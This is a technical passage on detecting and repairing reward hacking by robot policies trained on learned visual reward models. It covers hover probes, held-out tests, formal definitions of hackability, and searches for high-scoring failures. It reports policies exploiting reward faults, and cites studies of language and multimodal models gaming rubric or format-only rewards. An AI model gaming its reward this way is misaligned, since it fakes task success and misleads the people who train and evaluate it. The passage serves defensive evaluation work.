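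Resetting the scene also hides side effects. An arm that lifts the right cube but knocks over a glass gets full credit, because the new frames show the glass standing. In the drawer task, the share of executions that opened the wrong drawer at all, including successful ones, rose by 4.7 points, about as much as with the true measure. The repair does not help with a hover, which moves no other object.

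### Adding an outcome check

A separate check can lower the reward for executions that look good but fail. Luo and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict success from camera features, using outcome labels from the simulator, and multiplied its predicted probability of success by Robometer's score. The drawer version needed only 384 labelled executions, 91 of them successful. Three quarters of the 384 came from policies used in earlier development, including some trained on the learned reward, so the classifier's data included failures that policy training tends to produce.

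Further training of the partly trained policy raised its success rate from 23 to 38.5 percent with the combined reward, compared with 31.4 percent with Robometer alone. Over five runs, 133 failures of other kinds became wrong-object failures under the combined reward, compared with 189 under Robometer alone, so the classifier reduced the problem but did not remove it. If a direct measurement of contact or height is available, it is safer than a second learned model.

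### Using the same score differently

When the scores are sound but the returns are not, the engineer can leave the model alone. In an earlier example, a hover at 40 percent progress for 16 steps earned 6.4, while an eight-step lift earned 4.5. On a real arm, Fang and colleagues add the progress score to a penalty of 1 at every decision, except that a completed task has no penalty on its last one. With that rule, the same scores give

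$$G_{\text{hover}} = 16\,(0.4 - 1) = -9.6, \qquad G_{\text{lift}} = 4.5 - 7 = -2.5$$

and the lift comes out ahead. The rule needs a reliable signal that the task is complete. Like any penalty for waiting, it can also favour failing early.

In simulation, Fang and colleagues keep the ordinary reward of 1 for completing the task and add a limited reward for progress. After every five actions, the arm receives the progress score multiplied by $5/T_{\max}$, where $T_{\max}$ is the maximum episode length. This happens at most $T_{\max}/5$ times per episode, so progress adds at most 1 in total. Without discounting, a failure therefore receives at most 1 and a success at least 1, even if the model gives every hover a perfect score. But hovering could still receive more reward than a genuine attempt that fails, and so become more common early in training.

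On a real arm, adding the progress score to the same training raised success from 60 to 80 percent when stacking cups and from 40 to 70 percent when putting a ball in a basket. Each figure comes from ten trials, so the gains amount to two and three extra successes and could be due to chance.

Tan and colleagues warn of a "semantic trap", in which a robot collects high scores for intermediate steps instead of finishing the task. To avoid it, they use their reward model's progress score to shape the reward in a way that, like potential-based shaping, leaves the best policy unchanged. After they adapted the reward model to a new task with one human demonstration, a policy's success rate rose from almost zero to 95 percent in about 150 attempts on a real robot. That result is for the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the shaping contributed.

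Schroeder and colleagues also tried potential-based shaping, but found that the absolute progress score was sufficient as the reward. The two findings are compatible because SOLE-R1's score was the only reward. Without a task reward, potential-based shaping gives every behaviour that starts from the same state the same return, so the robot would have nothing to learn from.

An engineer with a trustworthy completion signal should therefore use the progress score as a shaping reward. Without one, rewarding absolute progress can work if the episode continues after the robot succeeds and the hover scores well below success. A third option is to use the model only to select good executions for a policy to imitate. Liang and colleagues note that selection only requires the model to rank the candidates correctly, whereas reinforcement learning can train a policy to exploit the score's errors.

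### Keeping the tests in the objective

Test-driven reinforcement learning makes the tests part of what the robot learns from. Yu, Wu and Ke (2025), in *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control*, apply two kinds of test to each complete trajectory. Pass-fail tests define the goal and return 1 or 0. Indicative tests return a number that guides learning. With $m$ pass-fail tests $z_i$, the aim is a policy for which

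$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i(\tau)\right] = m$$

A policy can reach this only by passing every test essentially every time. For the cube, the pass-fail tests could require that the named cube is off the table and still up at the end, and that the fingers are holding it. The indicative tests could measure the cube's height and the gripper's distance from it.

In each round of training, the robot first collects trajectories. The software then compares pairs of them to judge which is closer to passing every criterion. It uses a lexicographic rule, which considers one criterion at a time and moves to the next only to break a tie. The software fits a return that tends to be higher for the closer trajectory, and divides that return into rewards for individual time steps. The learning algorithm then uses these rewards to update the policy.

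If a hover receives too high a return, an engineer can add the condition it fails as another pass-fail test. The software then adjusts the learned return to fit that test throughout training. However, the learned return depends only on the indicative results, so every pass-fail condition needs an indicative test that responds to it. If the only indicative test measures the gripper's distance from the cube, a hover and a lift can have identical results and therefore identical returns, whatever the pass-fail results.

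Yu and colleagues prove that training moves a policy closer to passing all the tests if the return never increases as a trajectory gets further from passing. A constant return would meet that condition but give the policy nothing to learn from, so the proof also assumes that the return differs between at least some trajectories. In experiments on the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated control tasks, the method matched or outperformed hand-written rewards. A camera-based manipulation task would be harder, because software would first have to measure the test results.

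### New probes and old successes

A probe used to repair a reward is no longer an independent test of it. A model trained on 60 scripted hovers might learn to detect the script's unnatural stillness or the pattern of that table, and still give full reward to a hover that looks different. The retest therefore needs *held-out probes*, which are recordings not used in the repair.

If the same script produced every hover, the held-out recordings should vary more than the cube's position. They should also use a different gap, approach and object, and a person should steer some of them. Holding out one related shortcut entirely, such as fingers resting on the cube without squeezing, is also worthwhile. Luo and colleagues took a similar precaution with their classifier. They froze it before policy training began and fitted it without any executions from their reported training runs.

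Testing many repairs on the same recordings wears out the test even if no model trains on them. Suppose every version of a reward gives false credit to 5 percent of hovers. One version has a 4.6 percent chance of passing 60 hovers without a mistake. If the engineer tries ten versions whose mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - (1 - 0.95^{60})^{10} \approx 38\%$$

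The engineer must also rescore successes, because a reward that gives zero to everything passes any test made up only of failures. An over-corrected reward can pass even when scores are placed on a scale from idle ($h=0$) to success ($h=1$). Suppose that before the repair an idle arm scores 0.05, the hover 0.60 and a lift 0.90, which gives $h = 0.65$. Afterwards they score 0.05, 0.10 and 0.25. The reward passes with $h = 0.25$, but the gap between success and doing nothing has shrunk from 0.85 to 0.20, which noise in the scores could easily obscure.

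The most useful successes to rescore are those that resemble the failure, such as episodes where the arm pauses beside the cube before grasping it, brushes a neighbouring cube on the way, or recovers from a collision. In the main simulated part of the dataset by Fang and colleagues, 2,511 episodes show a collision that ends in failure and only 255 show a robot recovering from one. A model trained on such data could learn to treat every collision as a failure. Their labels also reduce the reward for shaky movements, and a robot's first successful lifts are likely to be shaky.

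### A repair-and-retest sequence

1. Before changing anything, divide the probes, controls and successes into a working set and a held-out set. Put at least one object, one approach and one related shortcut only in the held-out set.
2. Find the cause with the three checks, using the working set.
3. Make one repair at a time. Start with the conversion from score to reward if it is at fault, because that needs no new data. Retrain the model only if the evidence is visible and the model still misreads it.
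4. Rescore the whole working set, including the successes. Require a minimum gap between success and idling as well as a low $h$.
5. Build a probe against the repair itself. If a finger sensor now confirms the grasp, close the gripper on a different object. If a second camera now shows the gap, look for a position that hides it from both.
6. Fix the model version, prompt, cameras, frame sampling and conversion, then score the held-out set once.
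7. If the reward fails, move those recordings to the working set, return to step 2, and record a new held-out set for the next attempt.
8. If it passes, score the initial policy's executions again. The repair has changed the average score, so a failure that used to be below average may now be above it, and training could amplify that one instead.

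## What a passed probe leaves untested

A single hover that scores above a real lift shows that the reward has a fault. A pass is weaker evidence because it covers only the behaviours the engineer recorded, with the starting positions and camera used for the recordings. Sixty hovers without false credit put an upper limit on the false-credit rate for similar hovers, but they don't show how the reward would score a tipped cube.

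### Passing because of a fault

A test can also pass for the wrong reason. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) introduces small diagnostic tasks for algorithms that learn from human demonstrations or preferences. In two almost identical tasks, the learner can keep an episode going or end it early. Each step earns +1 in one task and −1 in the other, so the learner should keep going in the first and end early in the second.

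Two implementations of GAIL, an algorithm that imitates demonstrations, were biased towards long episodes. They matched the expert when continuing was right and did worse than random when stopping was right. A third implementation had the opposite bias. The first two would have passed a test that used only the +1 task, where continuing was right, because their bias favoured continuing.

A learned visual reward that gives credit mainly for motion will pass a test that compares a lift with a motionless hover, because it will rank the lift higher. But it may also rank a gripper that waves about beside the cube above a slow, careful lift. Adding a moving hover to the test would expose the fault. Freire and colleagues treat isolation and coverage as separate aims because a narrow test makes a failure easy to diagnose, but only a broad set of tests gives much confidence in a pass.

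### Faults that training never exploits

A failed probe doesn't prove that a robot will learn the shortcut. In one of the stacking placements that Luo and colleagues tested, training eliminated decoy stacks even though the near-red decoy had outscored the target.

Allada, Bhatia and colleagues drew the same distinction in *Auditing Manipulation Benchmarks Before Training*, when they looked for shortcuts in LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks. They audited the starting positions of objects, not a reward. In one group of ten tasks, the task files specify that the target object should start anywhere in a 5 cm square. The stored starting positions span at most 1.9 cm, and in six of the tasks the target always starts at the same point, so a policy could succeed by memorising where to reach.

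Their measure of this opportunity is the *placement radius*, the radius of the smallest circle that contains all of an object's starting positions $x(s)$:

$$R = \min_{c}\,\max_{s}\,\lVert x(s) - c\rVert$$

In a further test on one task, a simple controller received only the task's number and reached for the average stored position, without using a camera. It succeeded in 25 of 30 trials with the stored positions, but in only 10 of 30 when the target's position varied over the full square. The same controller succeeded in all 30 of the new trials when it received the target's true position, so the new positions were not too difficult for it to reach.

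The experiment shows that a shortcut was available, but not that any trained policy had used it. A version with a learned predictor of the target's position dropped from 19 successes to 13, which could be chance. Allada and colleagues therefore say that the radius alone does not certify how a policy behaves.

Their measure is also useful for checking a probe. Calculating $R$ from the logged positions would reveal a bug that resets the cube to the same point before every hover.

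### Can any reward be safe from hacking?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a formal definition of a reward that training can never exploit. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be a policy's expected return under the reward used for training and $J_2(\pi)$ its expected return under the true reward, which measures what people want. The two rewards are *hackable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

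$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ improves the training reward but makes the true result worse. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are *unhackable*.

The example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each clean room. The table compares this reward with two simpler training rewards, and the last row adds a policy that involves chance.

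| Policy | Reward for attic only | Reward for attic and bedroom | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the bedroom and kitchen | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Clean the kitchen always and the bedroom 90% of the time | 0 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

The attic-only reward is hackable because it ranks the first policy above the second, which cleans more rooms. The reward for the attic and bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. A policy that gains a point under this reward can lose at most one point by neglecting the kitchen, so the true reward never falls. This guarantee fails for the policy in the last row, which earns slightly less than cleaning the attic under the training reward (0.9) but almost twice as much under the true reward.

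Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If the robot may use any policy, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The same holds if the robot is limited to policies with close to the highest possible return, or to policies that are nearly deterministic. For a finite list of policies, however, there is always an unhackable reward that ranks some policies above others but doesn't rank the whole list exactly as the true reward does.

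A probe and its controls test a finite list of behaviours. A reward can rank all of them correctly and still be hackable over the full set of behaviours the robot could produce.

The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. A model that scores eight frames from a whole episode doesn't meet these conditions, so the theorem doesn't directly cover many learned visual rewards.

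The definition is also very strict, because it counts a wrongly ranked pair of policies even if the robot would never find either one, and even if their true values hardly differ. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking" and suggest measuring it by how likely training is to encounter such a pair.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to what an engineer observes. It starts from a reward that correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for that reward does worse on the true reward than the base policy did. Whether the drawer experiment by Luo and colleagues meets this definition depends on what a mistake costs. If a success is worth 1 and opening the wrong drawer costs $w$, the increases of 10.2 points in success and 10.9 in wrong-object failures change the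 average value of an episode by

$$0.102 - 0.109\,w$$

This is negative only if $w$ exceeds about 0.94. If opening the wrong drawer is no worse than any other failure, the trained policy has improved and isn't reward hacking under the definition.

### Low error before training

Testing a reward on more recordings from before training still doesn't show how a policy will behave once it has been optimised against that reward. Luo and colleagues cite Fluri and co-authors (2025) for the point that a policy optimised against a reward model with low prediction error can still have high *regret*, meaning that its true return falls far short of the best possible.

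Suppose a reward model scores every execution correctly except one kind of failure, which makes up one in a thousand recordings and gets 1 instead of 0. The model's average error across the recordings is 0.001, but a policy that learns to produce only that failure never completes the task. If the best policy always succeeds, this policy has the largest possible regret.

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour, explains that the effect of a model's scoring errors depends on how the scores are used. Occasional errors tend to average out when an engineer uses the model to choose from existing recordings. But a policy trained on the scores moves towards the executions that the model overrates, so one rare mistake can be enough to make the reward unusable.

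Statistical guarantees weaken for the same reason. A margin of error calibrated on one set of recordings holds only while later recordings come from the same distribution, and training changes that distribution. The upper limit calculated from 60 scripted hovers therefore doesn't apply to hovers a policy has learned.

### More capable policies

A stronger policy may easily exploit a fault that a weaker one does not. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested this with nine deliberately faulty rewards in simulations of traffic, a COVID response, blood glucose control and the video game Riverraid. Five of the rewards led to policies with low true reward. In four of those cases, the true reward fell suddenly once the policy's neural network reached a certain size.

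In one traffic task, a car had to merge onto a busy highway. The true aim included a short average commute, but the training reward used average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars a little, while larger ones learned to stop the car on the ramp. In an invented example, merging leaves all ten cars travelling at 25 metres per second. If one car parks instead and the other nine travel at 30, the average speed rises to 27, although the parked car never arrives.

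As well as network size, the researchers varied how finely the traffic policy could control its acceleration. Finer control left the training reward about the same but lowered the true reward. The researchers list a Riverraid reward that put too little weight on smooth flying among the four that did not lead to misalignment. But in a separate experiment, longer training on that reward first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

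A successful training run is weak evidence that the same reward will be safe with a larger network, a more precise arm or more training. A probe helps here because anyone can calculate the reward for a parked car without waiting for a policy capable enough to discover parking.

More recent evidence shows that training can also create failures in other kinds of model. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a model to answer questions about charts, using a reward that checked only the answer's format. The reward rose to 4.7 times its starting value, while accuracy rose to only 1.1 times.

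More freedom to change a policy doesn't always lead to more exploitation. In the drawer experiments, wrong-drawer failures rose much more with the selector that chose among 24 noise patterns than when Luo and colleagues trained all 251.7 million parameters of the policy, although the learning algorithms also differed.

### Searching for shortcuts nobody imagined

Designers can use shortcut probes to test only the shortcuts they imagine. To find others, engineers can use software in several ways to search for high-scoring failures.

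The engineer can briefly train a disposable policy on the frozen reward, sort its executions by score and check the highest-scoring ones against an independent measure of the outcome. Five rounds of the drawer training would take 630 executions, compared with 5,040 for a full run. In one case, 13 of the 16 highest-scoring executions had opened the wrong drawer, so watching those 16 clips would have revealed the fault.

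A short run can easily miss a shortcut. Luo and colleagues trained their selector 20 times across two tasks, two learned rewards and two learning algorithms, and wrong-object failures increased in 11 of those runs. If each run had a 40 percent chance of revealing the fault, as with Robometer and the near-red decoy, three independent runs would all miss it 22 percent of the time.

The selector can only choose among movements that the frozen policy already produces. Training the whole policy can create new behaviour, but a brief run will miss shortcuts that require skill, such as the planted Reacher bonus, which the arm found only after learning to hold its position.

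Inspecting only the final policy of a longer run can mislead an engineer. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies language models, recommends finding a candidate shortcut, measuring how common it is at widely spaced points in training, and then looking more closely where it starts to rise. This worked in three cases, mostly with shortcuts that left obvious patterns in the text. A hovering gripper might be as easy to count as those patterns, but a slightly weak grasp would be harder.

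**Search for the trajectory directly.** Instead of training a policy, software can search for the sequence of movements that the reward overrates most. In a simulator, the problem is

$$\max_{\tau}\; G(\tau) \quad \text{subject to } \tau \text{ failing the task}$$

where $G(\tau)$ is the return of trajectory $\tau$. Any high score the search finds is a false credit, provided that the simulator's outcome check is right.

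Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, developed a related method called ReQueST for improving learned rewards. It invents trajectories, asks a person to label them and retrains the reward model on the answers. One of its searches looks for false positives by maximising

$$\sum_t \hat R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) + \lambda \ln p(\tau)$$

The first term is the predicted reward for moving from state $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ with action $a_t$. The second favours trajectories that are likely under a learned model of the environment, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight this realism gets.

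The test of ReQueST used a simple navigation task with a goal in one corner of a square and a trap in the opposite corner. Training episodes started near the goal, so methods that learned only from behaviour in those episodes had almost no data about the trap. When the agent later started near the trap, it failed 75 percent of the time with those methods and never entered the trap with ReQueST. ReQueST searched for uncertain, low-scoring and unusual trajectories as well as false positives, so the result doesn't show how much the search for false positives contributed.

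The right degree of realism was hard to choose and differed between tasks. In the navigation task, the method needed the freedom to invent positions that the agent could not reach from its usual start. In an image-based car-racing game, it worked best when every trajectory was physically possible according to the learned model. Both tests used simulated users to provide the labels, and neither involved manipulation. For a robot arm, too much freedom could produce images that no camera would record, while too little would keep the search close to behaviour already in the data.

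Scoring can also make a direct search slow. Scoring 1,000 candidate trajectories of 20 frames each takes about five and a half hours at the earlier rate of one second per frame, and more than two days at GPT-5's nine seconds per frame. An unsuccessful search doesn't prove that the reward is sound, because the search may have stopped at a moderately high score and missed a higher-scoring shortcut.

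**Use other reward models as judges.** Wan and colleagues suggest scoring a policy before and after training with the reward it trained on and with a panel of models it did not train on. The share of the improvement that the panel confirms is

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{panel}}}{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}}$$

where $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$ is the increase under the training reward and $\Delta_{\text{panel}}$ the increase under the panel. If the training reward rises by 0.40 and the panel's score by 0.10, the panel confirms a quarter of the gain. This needs no outcome labels, and the executions where the judges disagree most are good ones to inspect.

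The method fails if the judges miss the same failure, as they did in the drawer data. Training on RoboReward-8B raised Robometer's average score by 0.057, while training on the true drawer opening raised it by 0.062. A check with Robometer would therefore have supported both improvements about equally. But wrong-drawer failures rose by 11.6 points with RoboReward-8B and by only 1.6 with the true drawer opening.

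Robotics researchers have only begun to test rewards in these ways. Wan and colleagues, whose literature search ended in early July 2026, found no shared benchmark that measures how easily a policy can exploit different learned rewards. Developers have mostly tested their own models. Luo and colleagues' later experiments were independent of the developers and used real training, but they tested for only one failure, chosen in advance. The researchers would have counted a new kind of shortcut among the "other failures". In Schroeder and colleagues' manual review of 100 executions, people sorted each failure by its cause, which made unexpected kinds easier to notice.

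### From simulation to hardware

Passing a probe in simulation doesn't test the reward on images from a real camera. Wan and colleagues describe researchers who scored one model on recorded video and on generated video of the same tasks. Its accuracy differed by eight percentage points, which the researchers attributed to errors in the generated images. An ordinary simulator produces different visual errors, but a learned reward may be sensitive to those too.

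A fault can also survive the move from simulation to a real arm. When Luo and colleagues used Robometer to score video of the initial drawer policy on a real arm, wrong-drawer failures averaged 0.59, almost the same as the 0.61 in simulation. The average over all executions was only 0.10 on the real arm, compared with 0.32 in simulation, so the wrong-drawer failures scored even further above average. The 0.59 comes from only ten executions. All the trained policies in that experiment had learned in simulation, so the experiment doesn't show what training on real images would have done.

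Some shortcuts exist only in simulation or only on hardware. In the game Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded a plane for surviving without shooting, and some policies exploited a bug that stopped the plane at the start while the game continued. No test on a physical machine would reveal a bug like that. Conversely, a simulator may leave out the reflections on a metal table or the worn pads of a gripper, so a probe run there would miss shortcuts that depend on them. If the robot will train in simulation and then work on hardware, the engineer needs to run the probe in both.

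A small number of real recordings can help correct a larger set of simulated ones. SureSim, an evaluation method covered by Wan and colleagues, pairs some real trials with simulated versions and shifts the simulated estimate by the average difference. Suppose 200 simulated hovers have an average $h$ of 0.20, on the scale where an idle arm has 0 and a real lift has 1. The engineer repeats 20 of them on the real arm and gets an average of 0.35, compared with 0.22 for the same 20 in simulation. The corrected estimate is

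$$0.20 + (0.35 - 0.22) = 0.33$$

This corrects the average but not the individual scores, so a few real hovers could still exceed the limit of 0.5. It also applies only to the kind of hover in the recordings. If a trained policy hovers differently, the gap between simulation and hardware may change, and the engineer has to measure it again.
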